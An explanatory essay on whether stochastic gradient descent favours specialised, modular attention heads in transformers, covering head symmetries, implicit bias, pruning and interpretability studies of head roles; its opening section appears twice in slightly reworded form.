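# Does stochastic gradient descent favour specialised, modular attention heads?

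## What is a specialised attention head, and what would count as a bias toward one?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into predictions, usually of the next token. Each of its attention layers contains several attention heads, small units that copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and the layer adds their outputs together. Researchers often find heads in trained transformers that have a recognisable job, such as copying the previous word. The architecture does not require this division of labour. Since the layer passes on only a sum, heads that each do a bit of everything can often produce the same result as heads that each do one thing. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, might still produce specialised heads more often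 than mixed ones. Whether it does so when both arrangements score equally well is a question about the training method, and the answer depends on what "specialised" and "bias" mean.

### How the heads of a layer add up

An attention head works on a list of vectors, one for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The head multiplies each vector by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another is a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, put about 79% of the weight on the first position and split the rest evenly. The head then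 averages the values, weighted by the attention pattern, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix.

For a layer with *h* heads, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the whole operation as

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

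where *X* has one row per position, the four matrices belong to head *i*, and $d_h$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. (Language models also mask out later positions, so that a head can draw only on the current token and what came before it.) Textbook descriptions usually stack the head outputs side by side and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation: cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes the sum above.

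In each term, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the query-key part, which sets where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect it only through $W_VW_O$, the output-value part, which sets what the head moves from there. Freezing the attention patterns makes the layer a linear function of its input. Linear functions are easy to split up and recombine, so the same layer output can come from quite different sets of heads.

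### Specialised, differentiated and redundant heads

Suppose the next word is easier to predict given the previous word and whether the current word has occurred before. One head can attend to the previous word, while another attends to earlier copies of the current word. Both heads are specialised, because each performs an identifiable part of the computation that the other heads in the layer do not.

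The best-known specialised heads work as a pair across two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a "previous token head" that copies the identity of each token into the position after it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that information to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous appearance, and makes that token more likely as the next output. For example, after "Ada Lovelace … Ada", the pair makes "Lovelace" more likely.

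Differentiated heads are heads whose weights differ, whether or not the difference is useful. Different-looking attention patterns are easy to mistake for a division of labour. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a clear example in a mathematically solvable model of attention. With little data and a weak penalty on large weights, the model's heads differ because they have fitted chance patterns in the training sample, and none has learned a separate feature of the process that generated the data.

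A redundant head repeats what other heads do, or can be removed with little effect on the model's performance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to create redundancy by replacing one head with two that have the same attention pattern, where one produces a share α of the original output and the other produces 1−α. The layer computes the same function for every α. Elhage and colleagues caution against reading a head's weights in isolation, since a head may ignore a token simply because another head already handles it. Researchers usually check for redundancy by removing heads from trained models and measuring how much performance drops.

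A modular solution is a setting of the weights in which separate parts of the network compute the separable parts of a task. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, give an example small enough to verify by hand. The prediction in their example depends on the last two tokens through the sum $A_1x_{t-1}+A_2x_{t-2}$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are fixed matrices. In the modular solution, one head attends only to $x_{t-1}$ and applies $A_1$, and the other attends only to $x_{t-2}$ and applies $A_2$. Now blend them. Let the first head put weights 2/3 and 1/3 on the two tokens and apply $2A_1-A_2$, and let the second head put weights 1/3 and 2/3 on them and apply $2A_2-A_1$. The total applied to $x_{t-1}$ is

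$$\tfrac{2}{3}(2A_1-A_2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(2A_2-A_1)=A_1,$$

and the total applied to $x_{t-2}$ comes to $A_2$ in the same way. The predictions are identical, although neither blended head has a job of its own. Any other mixing proportions would serve too, as long as the two heads mix differently.

Such blends also arise in training. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* used sequences built from several independent hidden factors, so the correct computation was known in advance. The task fixed only the heads' combined contribution, and trained heads sometimes handled one factor each and sometimes several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a language model's query and key matrices into learned components and found that most components had nonzero weight in every head. This is weak evidence of shared computation, since a nonzero weight may have little effect, but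 it is a reason not to assume that the head is the natural unit.

### Which changes to the weights make no difference

Some changes to the weights don't change the layer's function. Permuting the heads only reorders the terms of a sum. Within a head, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix *M* and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of *M* leaves every score the same. An analogous change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves the head's output the same.

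In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state a theorem that head permutations and these invertible changes are generically the only ways two layers can differ and still give the same output on every possible input. The theorem assumes that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads within a layer share the same query-key product. Rotary position encodings, which many recent models use, insert a rotation between the query and key matrices. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves far fewer allowed changes to that pair, though heads can still be reordered.

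None of these symmetries affects specialisation. They relabel heads or rewrite a head's weights in other coordinates, and a previous-token head remains a previous-token head. So if equal loss required equal outputs on every possible input, there would be almost no difference in specialisation for SGD to favour. The theorem does not apply to either example above. The split head violates the condition that query-key products be distinct, and the blended pair matches the modular pair only on the task's inputs, in which a fixed code marks each position. On arbitrary vectors, the two pairs would give different outputs. Training loss depends only on the inputs in the data, so the equal-loss set, meaning all weight settings that reach the same loss, is larger than the symmetries alone would make it, and the question about SGD concerns these additional settings.

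Head-permutation symmetry has a further consequence, this time for training. Write the loss as $L(a,b)$, where *a* and *b* are the weights of two heads. Swapping the heads changes nothing, so $L(a,b)=L(b,a)$, and it follows that wherever $a=b$ the gradient with respect to *a* equals the gradient with respect to *b*. Both heads then take the same step and are still identical afterwards. The same argument holds for the loss on any single batch of data, so the random choice of batches cannot separate identical heads either. (It does require identical weights. Two heads that behave alike but store their query-key part in different coordinates can receive different gradients.)

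Yüksel and colleagues saw this happen in a small model. When they started all its heads with the same weights, the model learned one attention pattern and never learned the others. In ordinary training, random starting weights create small differences between heads, which can then diverge.

### Gradient descent and implicit bias

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

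$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

with step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. It is often easier to analyse, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes, but computers can run only the version with finite steps. SGD replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a random batch of examples, which adds noise. Transformer developers mostly use relatives of SGD such as Adam, and more recently Muon, which transform the gradient before each step.

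Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. This explicit preference for smaller weights can break ties between solutions that fit the data equally well. In the blended pair, if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are orthogonal and equally large, the matrices $2A_1-A_2$ and $2A_2-A_1$ have five times the total squared size of the originals, so a penalty on them favours separate heads. The penalty on the query-key weights favours blending, because focusing on a single token takes larger scores than spreading attention two to one. Whichever effect is larger, the preference comes from the penalty and would influence any optimiser that minimised the same objective.

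Implicit bias is a tendency, not written into the loss, for training to reach some solutions rather than others with equal loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it to the algorithm, the starting point, the way the weights parameterise the function, and the path that training takes. For example, suppose two heads have the same fixed attention pattern, single numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ scale their outputs, and the task requires $v_1+v_2=2$. Every point on that line has zero loss. The gradient is the same for both numbers, so the starting point determines which solution gradient descent reaches. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), where the heads share the work equally, and from (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0), where one head does everything.

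In this toy case, gradient descent starting from zero has an implicit bias toward sharing. Other parameterisations can behave differently, and there are theorems about which solutions gradient descent selects in each, but such a bias need not favour specialised heads.

### Three reasons why heads might specialise

Specialised heads in a trained model can have three quite different causes.

**Specialised heads have a lower loss.** If every arrangement with shared heads has a higher loss than the best one with separate heads, any optimiser good enough to find the minimum will produce specialised heads. Catteau and colleagues study this possibility by examining the minimiser of a penalised training loss, regardless of how training might reach it. In their model, the minimiser becomes specialised once there is enough data.

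**The path of training leads to specialisation.** Training may pick up one pattern, stall, and then pick up another, with a different head separating from the others at each stage. This stalling and escaping is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Such an account explains when heads separate and in what order, but it doesn't necessarily show that an equally good shared solution existed. Even the explanation of timing is incomplete for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the link between these dynamics and head specialisation as not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

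**The optimiser selects the specialised solution from solutions of equal loss.** Training ends at the specialised solution with some regularity, even though a shared one would have done just as well. Only this case is an implicit bias in the strict sense.

Much of the literature on how specialised heads emerge concerns the loss or the path. The sudden appearance of induction heads during training, for instance, is compatible with all three causes. An optimiser can also select among equal solutions through the path it takes, so the causes can overlap in a single experiment. Yüksel and colleagues report that training consistently recovered the separate attention patterns in their main task, even though some blends of those patterns give exactly the same predictions. I think this is the right kind of evidence for an implicit bias, but it comes from a small artificial task and does not by itself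 show which part of training is responsible.

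## What is a specialised attention head, and what would count as a bias toward one?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into predictions, usually of the next token. Most current language models are transformers. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and the layer adds their outputs. Researchers who examine trained transformers often find heads with a recognisable job, such as copying the previous word. The architecture does not require this specialisation. Since the layer passes on only the sum, heads that each do a bit of everything can often produce the same result as heads that each do one thing. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, might still produce specialised heads more often than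 mixed ones. Whether it does so when both score equally well is a question about the training method, and answering it requires careful definitions of "specialised" and "bias".

### How the heads of a layer add up

A head works on a list of vectors, one for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) lay out the steps in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The head multiplies each vector by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value for every position. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another is a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, put about 79% of the weight on the first position and split the rest evenly. The head then uses these weights to average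 the values and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix.

For a layer with *h* heads, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the whole operation as

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

where *X* has one row per position, the four matrices belong to head *i*, and $d_h$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. (Language models also mask out later positions, so that a head can draw only on the current token and what came before it.) Many descriptions instead stack the head outputs side by side and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation: cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes the sum above.

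In each term, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect it only through $W_VW_O$, the output-value part, which determines what the head moves from there. With the attention patterns fixed, the layer is a linear function of its input. Linear functions are easy to split up and recombine, which is why quite different sets of heads can give the same layer output.

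### Specialised, differentiated and redundant heads

Suppose two facts help to predict the next word: what the previous word was and whether the current word has occurred before. One head can attend to the previous position, while another attends to earlier copies of the current word. Both heads are specialised, because each does an identifiable part of the computation that no other head in the layer does.

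The best-known specialised heads work as a pair across two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a "previous token head" that copies the identity of each token into the next position. An "induction head" in a later layer uses that information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely as the next output. For example, after "Ada Lovelace … Ada", the pair makes "Lovelace" more likely.

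Attention heads are differentiated if their weights differ, whether or not the difference is useful. Different-looking attention patterns are easy to mistake for a division of labour. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a clear case of differentiation without a division of labour in a mathematically solvable model of attention. With little data and a weak penalty on large weights, the model's heads differ because they have fitted chance patterns in the training sample rather than separate features of the process that generated the data.

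A redundant head repeats what other heads do, or can be removed with little loss of performance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) constructs redundant heads by replacing one head with two that have the same attention pattern, where one produces a share α of the original output and the other produces 1−α. The layer computes the same function for every α. Elhage and colleagues note that reading a head's weights in isolation can mislead, since a head may have no weight on a token simply because another head already handles it. Researchers commonly check for redundancy by removing heads from trained models and measuring how much performance drops.

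A modular solution is a setting of the weights in which separate parts of the network compute the separable parts of a task. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, give an example small enough to verify by hand. The prediction depends on the last two tokens through the sum $A_1x_{t-1}+A_2x_{t-2}$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are fixed matrices. In the modular solution, one head attends only to $x_{t-1}$ and applies $A_1$, and the other attends only to $x_{t-2}$ and applies $A_2$. Now blend them. Let the first head put weights 2/3 and 1/3 on the two tokens and apply $2A_1-A_2$, and let the second head put weights 1/3 and 2/3 on them and apply $2A_2-A_1$. The total applied to $x_{t-1}$ is

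$$\tfrac{2}{3}(2A_1-A_2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(2A_2-A_1)=A_1,$$

and the total applied to $x_{t-2}$ comes to $A_2$ in the same way. The predictions are identical, although neither blended head has a job of its own. Other mixing proportions would serve too, as long as the two heads mix differently.

This kind of sharing also occurs in trained models. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained attention heads on sequences built from several independent hidden factors, so the correct computation was known in advance. The task determined only the heads' combined contribution, and trained heads sometimes handled one factor each and sometimes several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a language model's query and key matrices into learned components and found that most had nonzero weight in every head. This is weak evidence of shared computation, since a nonzero weight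 may have little effect, but it is a reason not to assume that the head is the natural unit.

### Which changes to the weights make no difference

Some changes to the weights leave the layer's function unchanged. Permuting the heads only reorders the terms of a sum. Within a head, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix *M* and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of *M* leaves every score the same. An analogous change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ preserves the head's output.

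Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, state a theorem that head permutations and these invertible changes are generically the only ways to change a layer's matrices without changing its output on any input. The theorem requires that, in both the original and the changed layer, all matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Rotary position encodings, which many recent models use, insert a rotation between the query and key matrices. This allows far fewer changes to that pair, though heads can still be permuted.

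None of these symmetries affects specialisation. They relabel heads or rewrite a head's weights in other coordinates, and a previous-token head remains a previous-token head. So if equal loss required equal outputs on every conceivable input, SGD would have almost no room to favour specialised heads over others with the same loss. The theorem doesn't cover the split head, because its two copies share a query-key product. It doesn't rule out the blended pair either, because training loss depends only on the inputs in the data. The blended pair matches the modular pair on those inputs, in which a fixed code marks each position, but their outputs would differ on arbitrary vectors. The equal-loss set, meaning all weight settings that reach the same loss, is therefore larger than the symmetries alone would make it, and the question is whether SGD favours specialised heads among the additional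 settings.

Head-permutation symmetry also constrains training. Write the loss as $L(a,b)$, where *a* and *b* are the weights of two heads. Swapping the heads changes nothing, so $L(a,b)=L(b,a)$, and it follows that wherever $a=b$ the gradient with respect to *a* equals the gradient with respect to *b*. Both heads then take the same step and are still identical afterwards. The argument holds for the loss on any single batch of data, so the random choice of batches cannot separate identical heads either. (It does require identical weights. Two heads that behave alike but store their query-key part in different coordinates can receive different gradients.)

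When Yüksel and colleagues started all heads of a small model with exactly the same weights, the model learned one attention pattern and never learned the others. In ordinary training, heads start with random weights, and the small differences between them can grow.

### Gradient descent and implicit bias

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

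$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

with step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. It is often easier to analyse, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes, but in practice only the version with finite steps can run on a computer. SGD replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a random batch of examples, which adds noise. Developers of transformers mostly use relatives of SGD such as Adam, and more recently Muon, which transform the gradient before each step.

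Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, an explicit preference that can decide between solutions that fit the data equally well. In the earlier example of the blended pair, if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are orthogonal and equally large, the matrices $2A_1-A_2$ and $2A_2-A_1$ have five times the total squared size of the originals, so a penalty on them favours separate heads. A penalty on the query-key weights favours blended heads, because focusing on a single token takes larger scores than spreading attention two to one. Whichever effect is larger, the preference comes from the penalty and would influence any optimiser that minimised the same objective.

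Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it to the algorithm, the starting point, the way the weights parameterise the function, and the path that training takes. As a toy example, suppose two heads have the same fixed attention pattern, the numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ scale their outputs, and the task requires $v_1+v_2=2$. Every point on that line has zero loss. The gradient is the same for both numbers, so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), where the heads contribute equally, while gradient descent from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), where only the first head contributes.

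When training starts from zero, the implicit bias in this toy case is toward sharing. Other parameterisations behave differently, and theorems describe which solutions gradient descent selects in some of them, but such a bias need not favour specialised heads.

### Three causes of specialisation

Specialised heads may appear because they lower the loss. If every arrangement with shared heads has a higher loss than the best one with separate heads, any optimiser that finds the minimum will produce specialised heads. Catteau and colleagues study this possibility by analysing the minimiser of a penalised training loss, regardless of how training might reach it. In their model, the minimiser becomes specialised once there is enough data.

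Heads may also specialise because of the path training takes. Training may pick up one pattern, stall, and then pick up the next, with a different head separating from the others at each stage. This would explain when heads separate and in what order, but it would not necessarily show that an equally good shared solution existed. For large models, even the explanation of timing is incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the link between head specialisation and this stalling and escaping, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, as not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

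Finally, the optimiser may favour specialised heads over a shared solution with the same loss, so that training ends at the specialised solution fairly regularly. Only this case is an implicit bias in the strict sense.

Much of the research on how specialised heads emerge concerns the loss or the path. The sudden appearance of induction heads during training, for instance, is compatible with all three causes. These causes can also overlap, since the path may be how an optimiser selects among equal solutions. Yüksel and colleagues report that training consistently recovered the separate attention patterns in their main task, even though blends of those patterns would give exactly the same predictions. This is the right kind of evidence for an implicit bias, but it comes from a small artificial task and does not by itself show which part of training is responsible.

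### What would test for an implicit bias

A proper test needs a task with known modular and shared solutions of equal loss, and a measure of specialisation that the symmetries leave unchanged. It also needs a baseline without gradients. The simplest is "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a setting fits the data. If random solutions are as specialised as trained ones, the specialisation comes from the architecture, which has more modular solutions than shared ones, and not from SGD.

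In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) ran this kind of comparison for accuracy on new images, using small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random solution of their base network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% after full-batch gradient training. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient training therefore selected unusual solutions, by a margin that generally shrank as the data grew. Batch noise probably did not cause this selection, because full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

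The answer can also depend on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified model, matrix factorisation, that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider and, under somewhat different assumptions, better as it gets deeper. A finding about heads in a one-layer model might therefore not carry over to a deep one. Neither team studied attention heads, and the method is slow. Some of Pakman and colleagues' runs took more than 600 hours for networks of about 150,000 weights.

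An easier comparison keeps the loss fixed and changes the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that in linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, heads grow one at a time under gradient flow, and that a simplified version of Muon removes this behaviour. So the optimiser can change how heads develop during training. To show a bias in the outcome, runs would have to reach equal loss but divide the work among heads differently.

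One could also start training at a shared solution that already minimises the loss. The full gradient there is zero, so gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent do not move. SGD can still move if the gradients of individual batches are nonzero. A steady drift toward separate heads would be evidence that the noise itself favours them.

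## How specialised are the heads of trained transformers?

Trained transformers contain specialised heads, as we would expect if SGD favours them. They also contain heads with several unrelated functions, and many heads that researchers can remove with almost no loss in performance. It is uncertain how common each kind is, partly because the standard tests for specialisation can give conflicting results for the same head.

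### What happens when researchers remove heads

Much of the early evidence came from pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned translation models by giving each head a random on-off gate and penalising every gate that stayed open. On an English-Russian dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the translation score fell by only 0.15 BLEU points on a scale from 0 to 100. Specialised heads were pruned last, and many had roles a linguist would recognise.

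*Are sixteen heads really better than one?* (Michel, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment on BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads. Other researchers had found heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations. Michel's team trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then deleted one head at a time. Very few deletions changed the accuracy. In layers 2, 3 and 10, one well-chosen head did as well as all twelve.

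Those tests left the rest of the model intact. To prune every layer at once, the team needed a ranking of heads. They multiplied the output of each head *h* by a number $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after deletion, and measured how strongly the loss responds to it:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The average is over examples *x*. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads first removed up to 60% of heads without hurting performance, although the figure depended on the task and the model. This method could not reduce the model to one head per layer.

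If training had spread the work evenly over the heads, deleting more than half of them should have done serious damage. So in at least some of these models, training had concentrated the work in a few heads. Those heads may still not be specialised, because each could perform many different functions. Pruning also cannot distinguish a head that duplicates others from one whose function is rarely needed in the test data.

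Michel's team also pruned a smaller German-English model at different points in its training. After one or two passes through the data, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. By the third pass, there were signs of a split into useful and redundant heads. Eventually the team could remove 40% of the heads with about a 10% loss in performance.

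### How heads grow apart

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked the separation of individual heads. They trained a model with two attention layers of eight heads each to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large text collection. For each head, they estimated how tightly the loss constrains its weights.

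The definition uses volumes. Freeze all other weights at their trained values. Among the settings of this head's weights close to the trained one, take those that raise the loss by less than ε, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. The refined local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

Suppose a head had only two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, measured from their trained values, and the loss rose by $v_1^2+v_2^2$. The allowed settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ would be 1. If the loss rose by $v_1^2$ alone, they would form a strip with an area proportional to √ε, and λ would be 1/2. A lower coefficient means that the head's weights can change more freely without raising the loss much.

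"Refined" means that researchers can restrict the calculation to one part of the model, as here, and can measure the loss on data other than the training data. They cannot compute the volumes for a real network, so they estimate λ from the average rise in loss when the weights move randomly around their trained values. The estimate assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values.

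The heads' curves look alike early in training but then diverge, and heads with the same job end up with similarly shaped curves. To identify the jobs independently, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads, and eleven heads that mostly handle common word sequences or matching brackets. In the second layer, heads with simple rules, such as induction, had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many word sequences had high ones.

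Induction was partly divided between the two induction heads by type of text. Their coefficients were nearly identical on the training text, but on computer code one head had a clearly higher coefficient, meaning that its weights matter more there. Removing heads confirmed the difference. The predictions that depended most on this head tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. It also developed several thousand training steps after the other head.

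Some of the labels describe only part of what a head does. Wang and colleagues named each head after the pattern that explained the largest share of its affected predictions, even if that share was small. Matching brackets and quotation marks explained 98% of the predictions for one head, but similar paired patterns explained only 43% for another. Heads also changed roles during training. One first-layer head dealt with a set of word sequences at step 8,500 but was helping to match brackets by step 50,000.

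The coefficient is relevant to implicit bias because it describes the region of nearly equal loss around a trained head. But it describes only that region, and a solution with shared heads might lie far away. The model was also learning new kinds of prediction while the curves diverged, so the heads may have separated simply because that lowered the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that structure in the data is the likely cause.

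### One role, several roles, or a share of one

Large language models are much harder to survey. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of text.

One of these heads was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text, by attending from each line break to the previous one. On the broader sample, it also linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. These three behaviours accounted for most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do, and its internal activity fell into separate clusters for them.

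A second head was known for picking out the answer to multiple-choice questions, but the examples that activated it most contained no such questions. It seems to have a more general role of finding and copying the content that the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has this single role, but they have not tested this systematically.

The other two heads fall between these cases. One performs a loose form of induction, matching by rhyme. For example, from "gleam" it attends to the line break that followed "dream". The other attends from a country to a city outside that country. In 185 test sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, it attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time, but on ordinary text, many of its examples did not fit this description.

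Four hand-picked heads cannot show how common each type is. Luger and colleagues found the head with three roles without much searching and expect to find more like it. They also suspect that some roles are spread over several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Such roles can arise in toy models, but as of May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a large language model.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, came closer to a count. They worked with Pythia-160M, a small open language model with twelve heads per layer. For each layer they trained a replacement made of about 6,000 narrow units that together imitate the layer's output. Each unit can write in only one direction, and only 64 units are active at any token. He and colleagues then traced each unit back to the original heads and counted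 how many heads they needed to account for 90% of it:

| Original heads needed | Approximate share of units |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

The main text of their paper says that about 25% of units are spread across multiple heads, which matches this breakdown only if "multiple" means three or more.

Half of the units thus draw on more than one head, which seems to conflict with the lack of confirmed examples. Much of this conflict may depend on how a role is defined. One unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads, but each is an induction head that can be understood on its own. That looks more like redundancy than a role hidden across heads. The one-directional units also divide behaviour very finely. For example, He and colleagues found separate units for induction on surnames and on abbreviations. Luger and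 colleagues object that such methods split behaviours like copying into many pieces that may be better understood as one.

The same ambiguity affects claims about single heads. A head that performs induction for "you", surnames and abbreviations has one role or three, depending on how finely one divides the task. The ambiguity matters less in artificial tasks, where researchers define the subtasks.

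### Roles that move during training

We can't tell from a finished model how stable its heads' roles were during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten training snapshots from each of three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, followed later by A alone. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it put at least 50 times the baseline attention on the position after the first A.

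In each model, about two-thirds of the final induction heads passed this test within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But of all the heads in either the early or the final group, only 29% to 33% were in both. Some strong early induction heads lost the pattern, and other heads acquired it late.

Most heads in the trained models had no distinctive attention pattern on these sequences. Xu classified 52% to 81% of heads, depending on the model, as attending mainly to the first token. These heads may do nothing, or they may have a function that the artificial sequences don't trigger.

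Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also found changes inside the models while performance stayed stable. They studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 91.7% at the end.

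To find the responsible components, Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct verb in the original sentence, $G_b=\log\big(p(\text{correct})/p(\text{incorrect})\big)$. The same log-ratio, with the same two verbs in the same order, gives a value $G_s$ for a matching sentence whose subject has the other number. Two interventions on a component *C* then give

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G_b-G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G_b},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G_b-G_{C\leftarrow s}}{G_b-G_s}.$$

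Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when the component's activity is set to its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference shifts when the component's activity is replaced with its activity from the other sentence. For example, if $G_b=3$ and $G_s=-3$, an intervention that reduces the preference to zero gives a necessity of 1 if it used the average, or a sufficiency of 1/2 if it used the activity from the other sentence.

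In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a third controlled it later. By the end, that head and 18 neurons (units in the layers between attention layers) carried most of the signal. The heads responsible for agreement often changed in the smaller models too.

This is the closest evidence from language models to a drift among equally good solutions. The model went from using two heads for agreement to using one, while its performance on agreement barely changed. But the loss covers all text, and the model was still learning other things. The early heads may have become more useful elsewhere, in which case the loss drove the change. It is also unclear whether the final head does anything besides agreement, so a more concentrated circuit does not necessarily contain a more specialised head.

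### Two small tasks with different outcomes

Small artificial tasks make it easier to see which arrangements of heads would work. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. At each step, the model has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. One head is enough, since it can attend to that number and copy it.

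Both heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers, but later each copied a separate range. The local learning coefficient of the whole model fell during this change, so by that measure the division is a simpler solution. The heads also specialised without weight decay, although the split was weaker and noisier, and clearest for numbers below about 20.

Urdshals and Urdshals take this as a sign that networks naturally prefer simpler solutions. It is weak evidence for such a preference at equal loss, because the loss fell while the heads separated, so gradient descent could have separated them just by reducing the loss. However, the model trained without weight decay reached the lowest loss of any they trained, although its heads separated less completely. A clean split was evidently not needed for a low loss, and weight decay may explain some of the cleanness.

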